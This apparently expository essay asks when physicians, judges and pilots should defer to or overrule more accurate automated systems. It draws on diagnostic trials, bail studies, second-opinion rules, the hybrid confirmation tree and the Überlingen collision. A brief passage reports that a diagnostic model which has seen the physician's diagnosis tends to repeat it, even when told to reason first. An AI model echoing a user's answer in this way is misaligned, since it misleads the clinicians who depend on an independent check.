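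People who suffer from the extra mistakes deserve respect as well. In the nine-against-seven example, leaving every decision to the physician would mean 20 more mistakes per 100 patients. A patient who wants a human to decide may accept that risk for himself, but a judge can't accept it on behalf of the next victim of a defendant she releases, or a harmless defendant she detains.

### Having someone who can answer

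People may also want a decision-maker who can give reasons and respond to objections. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, rushing from patient to patient and prescribing what has worked before, without explaining or listening. The other treats free people. He asks about the illness, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato's characters have no doubt that the second doctor is better.

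Tasioulas is mainly concerned with judges, and he thinks discussions of AI in court have focused too much on whether its rulings would be correct. He adds explainability, answerability and reciprocity, which concern how a court treats the people before it. Other legal scholars reject this emphasis. Eugene Volokh argues that "what matters is the result, not the process", and would let an AI system replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges.

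Plato's example can't settle this dispute because the free patients' doctor probably also cures more of his patients. He learns about the illness by listening to them, and they cooperate because he has persuaded them. To find out how much answerability is worth by itself, we would have to imagine that the silent doctor cured more people. Many patients might then choose him, at least for a dangerous illness.

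The reasons people give can also be less informative than they sound. The bail judges who became stricter after someone else's violent crime are unlikely to have given that as a reason. Huq adds that officials already make many decisions without giving any reasons, and that a machine's designers settle many of the reasons for its decisions in advance, when they choose its aims and data. Those choices may be harder to change afterwards to suit the outcome. But a defendant who wants to say that the designers overlooked something about him still needs someone who can hear the objection and act on it.

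The physician can provide that even if she defers to the system, by telling the patient how often it has been right about similar patients, what she has checked, and what would change her mind. Tasioulas doesn't claim that these values rule out AI judges in every context. These values affect how a court or hospital should use a machine, but they seldom give anyone a reason to reject a particular recommendation.

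### A right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Huq asks whether anything could justify a right of this kind. Because people design and train every such system, he argues, the right must mean that a human gets involved after the machine has classified someone. (Susienka cites him in support of a right to a human decision, but he argues against a general one.)

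Catherine Taylor's story most clearly shows the case for a right to appeal to a human. She was an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that the case is troubling, but he doubts that giving everyone an appeal to a human would reduce mistakes overall, because people the machine had rightly refused would appeal too. He calls them the "Elizabeth Taylors". Some of them would win, and people with more money or education would probably appeal more often.

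These mistakes can also harm people. If an official gives housing to an Elizabeth Taylor, a family that needed it may go without. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm had correctly classified as dangerous, someone may get hurt. Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, where the city stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reason to distrust the authorities, but the change harmed families whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

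Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system with sound data that meets proper standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or by machines. Such a right would help future applicants more than it would help Catherine Taylor, who needed her own file corrected. Huq's objection to appeals is also weakest in cases like hers, because an official can usually check whether a database entry is wrong but may struggle to tell whether an applicant's story of hardship is true. An appeal limited to errors that others can verify would let in far fewer people like Elizabeth Taylor.

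In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes of that right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He still wants people to have more power to shape and contest automated decisions, but thinks putting a human in the loop can't achieve this alone.

Huq makes one large concession, which is that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element and will remain so for the foreseeable future. He was writing in 2020 about tools that predict outcomes from past data. A current language model can ask a patient what he is afraid of and take the answer into account. If it does this well, the physician can no longer justify an override by saying that the machine ignored the patient's values. She has to show that it misunderstood them or gave them the wrong weight.

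### Choices in which no option is best

In some decisions, even a complete list of facts and values may leave no best answer. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls these hard choices. Her examples include whether to become a physician or an architect, and whether to live in the city or the country. Each option is better in some ways, but neither is better overall, and they aren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

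Being on a par differs from being equally good. If two drugs were equally good, a small discount on one would settle the choice, but Mary could find surgery and hormonal treatment on a par, and then a small discount on the surgery wouldn't settle hers. Chang argues that people may flip a coin when they face uncertainty or options that can't be compared at all, but that in a hard choice the options themselves never make this permissible. A machine that picked a treatment for Mary at random, or announced that surgery scored slightly higher, would treat her choice as a different kind of problem.

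Chang thinks machines will make more and more choices for people, and proposes designing them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human at that point. This proposal is also the best reply to the view that hard choices are a general reason to override machines. If the system presents two treatments as on a par and lets Mary choose, she has nothing to override. But she has good reason to set its ranking aside if it presents one treatment as clearly best when it isn't.

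But a hard choice doesn't give Mary's physician the authority to choose for her. A choice may also look hard only because nobody has explained the facts. Mary might find the two treatments on a par until she learns that surgery would save 30 more women in every 100.

### When a guess passes for a value

A physician who has lost an argument about the facts can claim that she was talking about values. "This patient wouldn't want to be in hospital" is harder to challenge than "I think it's indigestion", because nobody records how often physicians are right about values. If she cites the patient's wishes to defend her diagnosis, she still hasn't explained why it should be trusted over that of an algorithm with a better record.

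One way to find out is to work out what her decision implies. If she accepts the system's estimate of the 68-year-old's risk and still sends him home, she must think that a missed heart attack is no worse than a certain number of needless admissions:

| System's estimate of his risk | Discharge makes sense only if a missed heart attack is |
|---|---|
| 5% | no more than 19 times as bad as a needless admission |
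| 20% | no more than 4 times as bad |
| 70% | less than half as bad |

Many people could accept the implication at 5 percent, especially if the patient was his disabled wife's only carer, but hardly anyone could at 70 percent. A physician who still favours discharge at 70 percent probably doesn't believe that figure, in which case her disagreement is about facts. She then needs the kind of evidence that would justify overriding a more accurate machine, such as the wrong name on a blood sample.

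She can also ask whether she would still send him home if she were certain that the system's figure was right. If she wouldn't, she disagrees with the system about the facts, not about values. It helps to write down her threshold before seeing the estimate, because if the estimate is 20 percent, she could easily convince herself afterwards that her threshold had been 25 all along.

Next, she should check where the value came from. "He wouldn't want to stay" is itself a guess about a fact, and she can ask the patient. He may say that a neighbour can look after his wife and that he is terrified of dying at home.

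A person's decisions over many cases can also show that she is relying on a guess about the facts rather than on different values. A judge who simply cares more about liberty than the algorithm's designers did should release more people, but still release the least risky ones first. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm even after the researchers allowed for leniency and the seriousness of the offences, so neither of those values explains their results.

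Values can also distort a judgment of fact. A physician who knows how badly a patient wants to go home may start to see his symptoms as milder than they are. She then tells him that his heart is probably fine, when she should have told him that there is a 20 percent risk and asked whether he was willing to take it. He might still have gone home, but he would have known the risk he was taking.

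## When there is time: deferring, overruling or asking a second person

Suppose the physician has made all three checks. The system has a better record than she does on patients like the 68-year-old, she has found no problem such as a wrong name on a blood sample, and the system's threshold for admission suits what the patient wants. She still thinks he has a stomach complaint. He is stable, so she has an hour or two to deal with the disagreement. Millar and Kerr left open whose view should win in such a case if comparing reasons doesn't settle it.

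Pozzi and colleagues sort the existing answers into deferring to the algorithm, overruling it and seeking a second opinion. Each has respectable defenders, and researchers have tested something close to each.

### Deferring to the system

Pozzi and colleagues describe a qualified form of deference that Grote and Berens defend. A dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. Without knowing more about how the algorithm reached its answer, she can't easily tell how much weight to give it. But it probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians, so Grote and Berens think that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". Bjerring and Busch go further, because they assume a system that is clearly superior to the physician.

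On Grote and Berens's reasoning, the dermatologist is deferring to a group of colleagues whose opinions the algorithm learned from. That is a weaker reason to defer than a good track record. Watson for Oncology had also learned from experts, and nobody had shown that it did better than the oncologists who used it. If the dermatologist and the algorithm are equally accurate and equally confident, she will do just as well on average by keeping her own diagnosis.

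Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and that deference leaves too little room for a clinician's trained "gut feeling" and for what patients say about their illness. They also worry that a physician who defers may be unable to give the patient reasons for the decision. The first two objections are good reasons to check carefully whether the machine really has the better record and whether the physician has information it lacks, but a physician who has already made those checks can't use the same objections again. The third repeats the earlier concern about answerability, and she can meet much of it while still deferring.

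### Overruling what nobody can verify

Many guidelines give humans the final decision. The Montreal Declaration of 2018 calls for this in decisions that affect someone's life or reputation, if there is time. The World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI systems, and the American Medical Association wants a human in the loop who can do so, with few exceptions. Some writers say that one reason for a physician to override a system is being unable to verify its output.

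With this approach, a physician can catch a machine's errors, patients may accept its use more readily, and everyone knows who is responsible. But as Pozzi and colleagues point out, the guidelines require that humans be able to overrule the machine "when necessary" without specifying when that is. They mention the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, where five people suffered serious injuries in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. A guideline requiring the power to override would not have prevented that.

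If the physician cannot check the system's output, that alone gives her no evidence about whether it is right. She would have evidence against its recommendation if, for example, she repeated the blood test and got a normal result where the system had used a raised one. If she overruled an opaque system every time she disagreed with it, she would be only as accurate as she is without it, and so less accurate than the system.

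### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise they call the rule of disagreement. The physician and the system each make their own diagnosis. If the two agree, nothing more needs to happen. If the system contradicts the physician, the case counts as a disagreement "requiring a second opinion of another physician".

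Their argument starts with two physicians who disagree. They normally count as equals, so each should become less confident on learning of the disagreement. They can then exchange reasons. One may point to a shadow on the scan that the other missed, and the other may change her mind or explain why it doesn't matter. Whoever makes the final decision can justify it by what came out of that exchange.

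Kempt and Nagel think that a physician can't have this kind of disagreement with a machine. She can give the system reasons, but it won't respond to them as reasons. If she adjusts its settings until its answer seems sensible to her, she has only made its output match her opinion. Methods for explaining AI systems don't solve the problem, in their view, because she has to interpret the explanations and brings her own assumptions to them. She mustn't ignore the system's diagnosis, since its purpose is to check hers, so she has to justify disagreeing with it even though she can't argue with it.

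(Kempt and Nagel were writing before physicians could hold a conversation with a diagnostic system. A current language model does respond to objections, and it may even change its answer. Whether it does so because the objection is good is another matter.)

Kempt and Nagel add a comparison to argue that accuracy isn't enough. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague writes down a different diagnosis and then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow the first physician to adopt this diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

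This seems wrong. Suppose the colleague was a radiologist who had reported a tumour on a scan. If he died overnight, his hospital wouldn't throw the report away, and the patient's physician could reasonably act on it and take responsibility for doing so. Having another radiologist look at the scan would be sensible if there was time, but mainly because the first might have been mistaken. The comparison shows that someone living has to answer for the decision, but it doesn't follow that this person can't rely on someone, or something, that is unable to answer for it.

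Pozzi and colleagues raise more practical objections. A second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. The second physician may suggest a third treatment, or may share the first physician's blind spots. The rule also treats agreement between the physician and the system as safe, although both can be wrong.

They think people are too quick to assume that one side of a disagreement must be right, when it can also prompt the physician to look again or choose something between the two recommendations. This is good advice whenever a further test could settle the matter, but if the 68-year-old's next blood test is unclear, the physician still has to admit him or send him home.

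### Tool or authority

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) make an argument that would spare the physician most of this trouble. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, they argue that medical AI is a useful tool, not an authority on what to believe. They say doctors get their authority from medicine's scientific method, which looks for causes and tests them, while AI systems find statistical correlations. They conclude that AI should be subordinate to the authority of medical practice as long as medicine requires knowledge of causes as well as correlations.

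They have a point about treatment. A system could learn from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a certain lung disease rarely die, and classify them as low-risk. If these patients survive because hospitals always send them straight to intensive care, sending them home would be dangerous. A physician who understands why they survive would see the danger, which isn't apparent from the correlation alone.

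Calling a diagnostic system a tool doesn't settle how far to trust it. A thermometer can't identify the cause of a fever, but a physician who thinks a child's forehead feels cool should still believe a reading of 40 degrees, because the thermometer measures temperature better than her hand does. The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic system that has been right more often than physicians about which patients are having a heart attack.

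The word "authority" can also suggest too much. Pozzi and colleagues cite a definition by the philosopher Arnon Keren, on which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Nobody should treat a diagnostic system that way, because a physician who sees the wrong name on a blood sample shouldn't disregard what she saw. To defer, a physician only has to admit that her evidence is too weak to outweigh the system's record.

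### What clinicians' rejections were worth

These positions predict different results when clinicians reject a machine's advice. If overruling is a good general policy, the clinicians should usually be right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. At a hospital in Seoul, 13 clinicians looked at 100 photographs taken inside patients' ears and chose between two middle ear diseases and neither. Three months later they reviewed the same photographs with an AI system's diagnosis beside each one. The system was right on 95 of the 100. On their own, professors had been right on 79 percent, senior residents on 65 percent and junior residents on 54 percent.

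In 499 of the 1,300 readings, a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the system's. The clinicians switched to the system's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 95.9 percent of those cases. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or 31.7 percent.

The gap between those percentages makes rejecting the advice look worse than it was. Clinicians tended to reject the system's diagnosis when it really was doubtful, so accepting it in those 104 readings wouldn't have made them right 95.9 percent of the time. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. The system misread 5 photographs, so the 13 clinicians met a wrong suggestion 65 times. They accepted 16 of these. At most 49 can therefore be among the 104 they rejected, which means that the system was right in at least 55 of those readings. It can't have been right in more than 71, because the clinicians were right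 in 33. The same calculation works for each group:

| | Rejections | Clinician right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| Senior residents | 30 | 14 | 10 to 16 |
| Junior residents | 48 | 8 | 32 to 40 |
| All | 104 | 33 | 55 to 71 |

The clinicians as a group would have done better to accept every suggestion from the system, but nearly all of the loss came from the junior residents. When the professors and senior residents rejected the system's diagnosis, they were right about as often as it was. The system was far more accurate than they were overall, so they had some ability to tell when it was wrong, but not enough to gain by overriding it.

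The study isn't a fair test of a physician who can examine the patient, because the clinicians saw only the photograph and so had no information that the system lacked. Yi and colleagues also left out every photograph on which two specialists had disagreed, and these were probably the hardest ones. Because everyone read the photographs without help first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some diagnoses may also have changed by chance in the three months between readings. In 33 readings, a clinician who had at first agreed with the system and been right gave a wrong diagnosis the second time, and the system is very unlikely to have caused those errors.

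### Two heads and the better of the two

A physician with a diagnostic system might still do better than either alone if each caught the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see how often this happened. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

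People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

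One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether to believe the AI about it. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between senior and junior residents in Seoul. If they are right, the case for overriding a more accurate machine is weaker, because the people with the most to gain from its advice would be the least able to tell when to reject it.

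Most of those experiments predate the use of large language models in medicine, but newer trials of better systems on harder cases have had much the same result. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult written cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent for doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

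The doctors in this trial made more mistakes by keeping their own answers than by following GPT-5. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. If the doctors had never changed their answers, they would have avoided that one mistake but missed the 85 corrections.

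Rare diseases show the same pattern on a larger scale. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines the answers of several language models. The system had to notice that a patient might have a rare disease, diagnose it, choose a treatment and predict the outcome. The study included 23 physicians from ten hospitals and 1,287 cases, 371 of them rare diseases. The system got every step right in 21.3 percent of the rare cases, compared with 10.0 percent for physicians who could see its output and 0.8 percent for physicians alone.

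Most of the difference arose at the start, where unaided physicians recognised 37 percent of the rare cases and the system 78 percent. After seeing the system's output at that step, the physicians corrected about half of their wrong answers and changed about 7 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the output, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't measure it.

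A more careful way of working together can nearly close the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment of a case, compared it with the physician's and commented on where they differed. Seventy physicians tried it on cases that were graded for diagnosis, reasoning and next steps. Physicians using ordinary resources scored 75 percent, those who consulted the AI after forming a view scored 82 percent, and those who consulted it first scored 85 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main analysis and 90 percent in the abstract, but its lead over either group that used it wasn't statistically significant. Still, there was no sign that the physicians improved on what the AI could do alone.

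None of these trials measured what happened to patients. Written cases also give the AI all the relevant facts, already organized, whereas in practice someone first has to find out that the pain eased after an antacid. The trials are therefore good evidence of how physicians respond to advice, but weaker evidence of how much a hospital would lose by letting physicians make the final decision.

### Why people misjudge advice

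People sometimes trust a machine too little, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. They asked people to bet on either an algorithm or a human forecaster, after letting some of them watch the algorithm make forecasts. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen the human make bigger ones.

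This can distort a physician's judgment without her noticing. If the system wrongly recommended admission for two of her patients last week, she may remember those cases vividly and forget the twenty it got right. She would then feel she had learned something new about its weaknesses, although its record already included such mistakes.

People can also trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment made the bias easy to see by first building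 trust and then supplying far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, but it does show that even experts can follow bad advice on images they would otherwise read correctly.

In a newer study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors talked to simulated patients, sometimes while an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 percent without it. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of consultations in which they could see its suggestion and 38.8 percent of those in which they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance. People who seem to trust a machine blindly may therefore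 often be making the same mistake independently.

People are both too suspicious of AI advice and too trusting of it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating how readily a person takes advice from how well she tells good advice from bad. Across ten sets of decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they responded only weakly to the quality of the advice. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would make them accept more of both its good and its bad advice, and warning them about its errors would make them accept less of both.

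Explanations may not help people tell the difference, and they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians became less accurate when they received advice from a deliberately biased AI, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

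### Letting a second person break the tie

If people are bad at judging a machine's advice, one solution is not to ask them to. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse, nobody sees the machine's answer before giving their own:

1. A person and an AI system each decide the case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
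3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also independently, and that answer is final.

At least one human has always approved the final answer. The chance that it is right is easy to calculate if everyone's errors are independent. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, then

chance that the tree is right = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second term covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her. The third covers cases where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it.

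In the nine-against-seven example, the first physician and the machine are both right about 63 patients in 100 and disagree about 34. The second physician gets 70 percent of those 34 right, or about 24. The tree therefore gets about 87 patients right, many more than one physician alone but three fewer than the machine alone.

The same pattern appeared when Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing collections of real human and AI judgments, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. But it did worse than the machine alone in all six collections.

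*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten collections, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 cases out of 100. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. From the rates that Berger and colleagues report, one can work out how many of the 34 each way of deciding would get right:

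| Who decides the 34 disagreements | Right when the AI is right (21) | Right when the AI is wrong (13) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, without advice | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, independently | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers less often than the first person did, because cases that fool one person and the AI tend to fool others too. But she had no earlier answer to defend, and she made up for this by agreeing with the AI much more often when it was right. On these averages, asking her was about as accurate as following the AI, which was right in 77 percent of all cases. In the six earlier collections, following the machine would have been better, even for predicting new arrests, where it was only slightly more accurate than the people.

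The tree fails when people are hardly better than chance. People could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only 51 percent of the time, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Asking a second person therefore overturned many of the AI's correct answers. By the formula, the tree would be right in only about 70 percent of cases. In three comparisons on these reviews, people who saw the AI's advice with some kind of explanation did better than the tree.

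Asking a second person also takes staff time. The tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, and an emergency department may have no one to spare at night. The extra time is easier to justify where two people already check every case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and an AI system could replace one of them as long as another radiologist was available to settle disagreements.

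### When two physicians agree against the machine

The tree resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule, and its results support part of it. Bringing in a second physician is probably better than letting the first decide after seeing the system's answer. But their rule leaves the final decision with the physician in charge, who could ignore the second opinion for the same reasons she ignored the system. The rule would work better if she had to accept the second opinion, or at least explain in writing why she hadn't.

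The harder question is whether two physicians who agree have good enough grounds to override a more accurate machine. The tree lets them. If everyone's errors are independent, the answer depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the physicians:

| Each physician is right | Two who agree are more likely right than the machine only if it is right less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% of the time |
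| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |

In the nine-against-seven example, the machine is still more likely to be right when two physicians agree against it. Out of 1,000 patients, the physicians would agree against it and be right in 49 cases and wrong in 81. Three physicians who all agreed against the machine would be slightly more likely to be right than it was. But real physicians share some of their errors because they attended similar medical schools and read the same textbooks, so it would probably take more than three.

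This is a serious problem for using the rule of disagreement to justify overrides. If a colleague merely agrees that it is the stomach, the physician gains some support, but the machine is so much more accurate that the physician should still admit the patient. If the machine were right 75 percent of the time instead of 90, the colleague's agreement would be enough to justify a discharge, provided that a wrong discharge was no worse than a wrong admission. A wrong discharge is much worse when the patient may be having a heart attack, so the physician would need more than a bare majority.

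A second physician can do more than vote, however. Bokov and colleagues point out that a second opinion may uncover missing or contradictory information and change the plan for tests or treatment, even when the diagnosis stays the same. The colleague might notice that the blood sample is someone else's, or ask the patient a question that nobody had thought of. Having to explain the decision aloud might also expose flaws in the first physician's reasoning. The tree leaves all this out because Berger and colleagues built it on a computer by combining judgments that people had already made separately. No second person talked to the first or knew that there was a disagreement.

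If the physician tells her colleague that the system is being overcautious again, the colleague is likely to agree. The colleague should first examine the patient and write down her own diagnosis without knowing who said what. Then the two can compare reasons, as Kempt and Nagel want. The system should also make its diagnosis before it sees the physician's, because a model that has already seen hers tends to repeat it. Everett and colleagues found signs of this even though they had instructed their model to finish its own analysis first.

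The second person should also be the most experienced one available. *Beyond AI advice* found that a strong second person improved every partner's results, while a weak one left partners slightly worse off than if they had taken the AI's advice. A junior resident who disagrees with the system should therefore ask a senior physician rather than another junior. If the senior physician examines the 68-year-old and can point to something specific that the system missed, they have a reason to send him home. If she only shares the junior's impression, he should stay.

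## When there is no time to compare reasons

A senior colleague may take half an hour to reach the 68-year-old's bed, but some disagreements with a machine have to be settled in seconds. Millar and Kerr built their argument around such emergencies. Someone with so little time knows that she disagrees but can't find out why, because she can't open an old file, repeat a blood test or check what information the machine used. She has to rely mostly on how often she and the machine have each been right before, which favours the machine.

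Urgency takes away the chance to look for reasons to override an algorithm, but it doesn't make the algorithm more accurate or weaken a reason the person has already noticed. If a physician notices the wrong name on a blood sample as she picks up the chart, she has as good a reason to set the recommendation aside in an emergency as she would when she has more time.

### The price of a delay

In the nine-against-seven example, the machine is right in 79 percent of its disagreements with the physician. Suppose that a review, with a repeated test and a second physician, would raise the share of correct decisions to 90 percent. Out of 100 such patients, 11 more would get the right decision, but all 100 would have to wait for it. The review is worth it only if

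average cost of waiting < (0.90 − 0.79) × what is at stake

The loss from waiting must be less than 11 percent of the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one, both made immediately. If each minute loses half a percent of that difference, the physician can spend up to 22 minutes on the review. If each minute loses 5 percent, she has about two minutes, and she should follow the machine.

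She could easily overestimate what a review would add if she compares it with her own judgement instead of with deferring to the machine. She is right in only 21 percent of the disagreements, so the review seems to gain her 69 percentage points, and she might accept a very harmful wait to get them. But deferring would gain her 58 of those points immediately, so the review adds only 11. The more accurate the machine is, the less a review can add. If the machine were right in 95 percent of disagreements, even a perfect review would be worth no more than 5 percent of what is at stake.

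The doctor can sometimes avoid this drawback by following the machine's recommendation first and reviewing it afterwards. She can admit the patient, repeat the test and send him home in the morning if the result is clear. This works because an admission is easy to undo, unlike a pilot's choice of manoeuvre on a collision course.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich responsible for both aircraft was working alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict too late to keep them the required distance apart.

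Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to detect when one is getting dangerously close. It first warns the pilots of traffic, and if the danger persists, it issues an order to climb or descend. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

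| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller begins an order to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys | TCAS orders a climb, just as the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to the controller | |
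| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, noticed the contradiction at once and said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

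The Tupolev crew overrode TCAS to follow the controller, not because they trusted their own judgement more. The controller might have had information that TCAS lacked, such as the position of a third aircraft above them, but there was no other aircraft in the area. He had also begun his order before TCAS issued its own, and he didn't know that the two conflicted. The Tupolev crew never told him, and the Boeing crew couldn't report their descent earlier because the radio channel was busy. His order was therefore no evidence that climbing was dangerous.

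### Why one crew can't safely override alone

When two aircraft both have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio so that the crews get orders to move in opposite directions. Each crew has five seconds to begin a gentle manoeuvre, which should reach about 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If TCAS later strengthens the order, the crew has only 2.5 seconds to respond. A crew that spends ten extra seconds discussing the order loses about 250 feet of separation.

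The safety of each crew's choice depends on what the other crew does. Suppose that a crew that climbs or descends moves 700 feet before the paths cross, which is roughly what the time over Überlingen allowed. The vertical gap between the aircraft would then be:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs | 700 feet | 1,400 feet |
| Tupolev stays level | 0 feet | 700 feet |
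| Tupolev descends | 700 feet | 0 feet |

The controller's plan could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS's plan would have worked if both crews had obeyed it. The planes collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Climbing would have been safe for the Tupolev whether the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS or did nothing, but descending was safe only if the Boeing crew disobeyed, which the Tupolev crew had no reason to expect.

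TCAS gives the two crews opposite orders, so a pilot who overrides it can make it fatal for the other crew to obey. That is a reason to defer that has little to do with how accurately the system predicts. Even a pilot with an unusually good eye for traffic should follow the order, because the other crew is acting on the opposite one and can't know that she has decided differently. The physician doesn't have this reason to defer, since overriding the hospital's system doesn't make it dangerous for the physician in the next room to follow it.

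### How the rule changed

The correct rule, to follow TCAS over a controller, was in print by 2002, but not all guidance stated it clearly. A 1998 training leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities advised pilots to follow it. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order, but it also called air traffic control the "main and major condition of collision avoidance" and listed the response to a climb order as a recommendation. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to the operator, its pilots had never experienced a real TCAS alert. BFU named the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as one of the accident's underlying causes.

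Some rules also contained an exception that was quick to apply but unreliable. German guidance let pilots disregard an order if they saw the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to change course. The Tupolev crew saw the Boeing's lights, but nobody can safely judge another aircraft's height by eye on a dark night with nothing to compare the lights to.

A near-collision over Japan seventeen months earlier had shown the danger. One airliner followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS had ordered a climb, while the other was descending on its own TCAS order. About 100 people were injured in the violent last-second manoeuvre.

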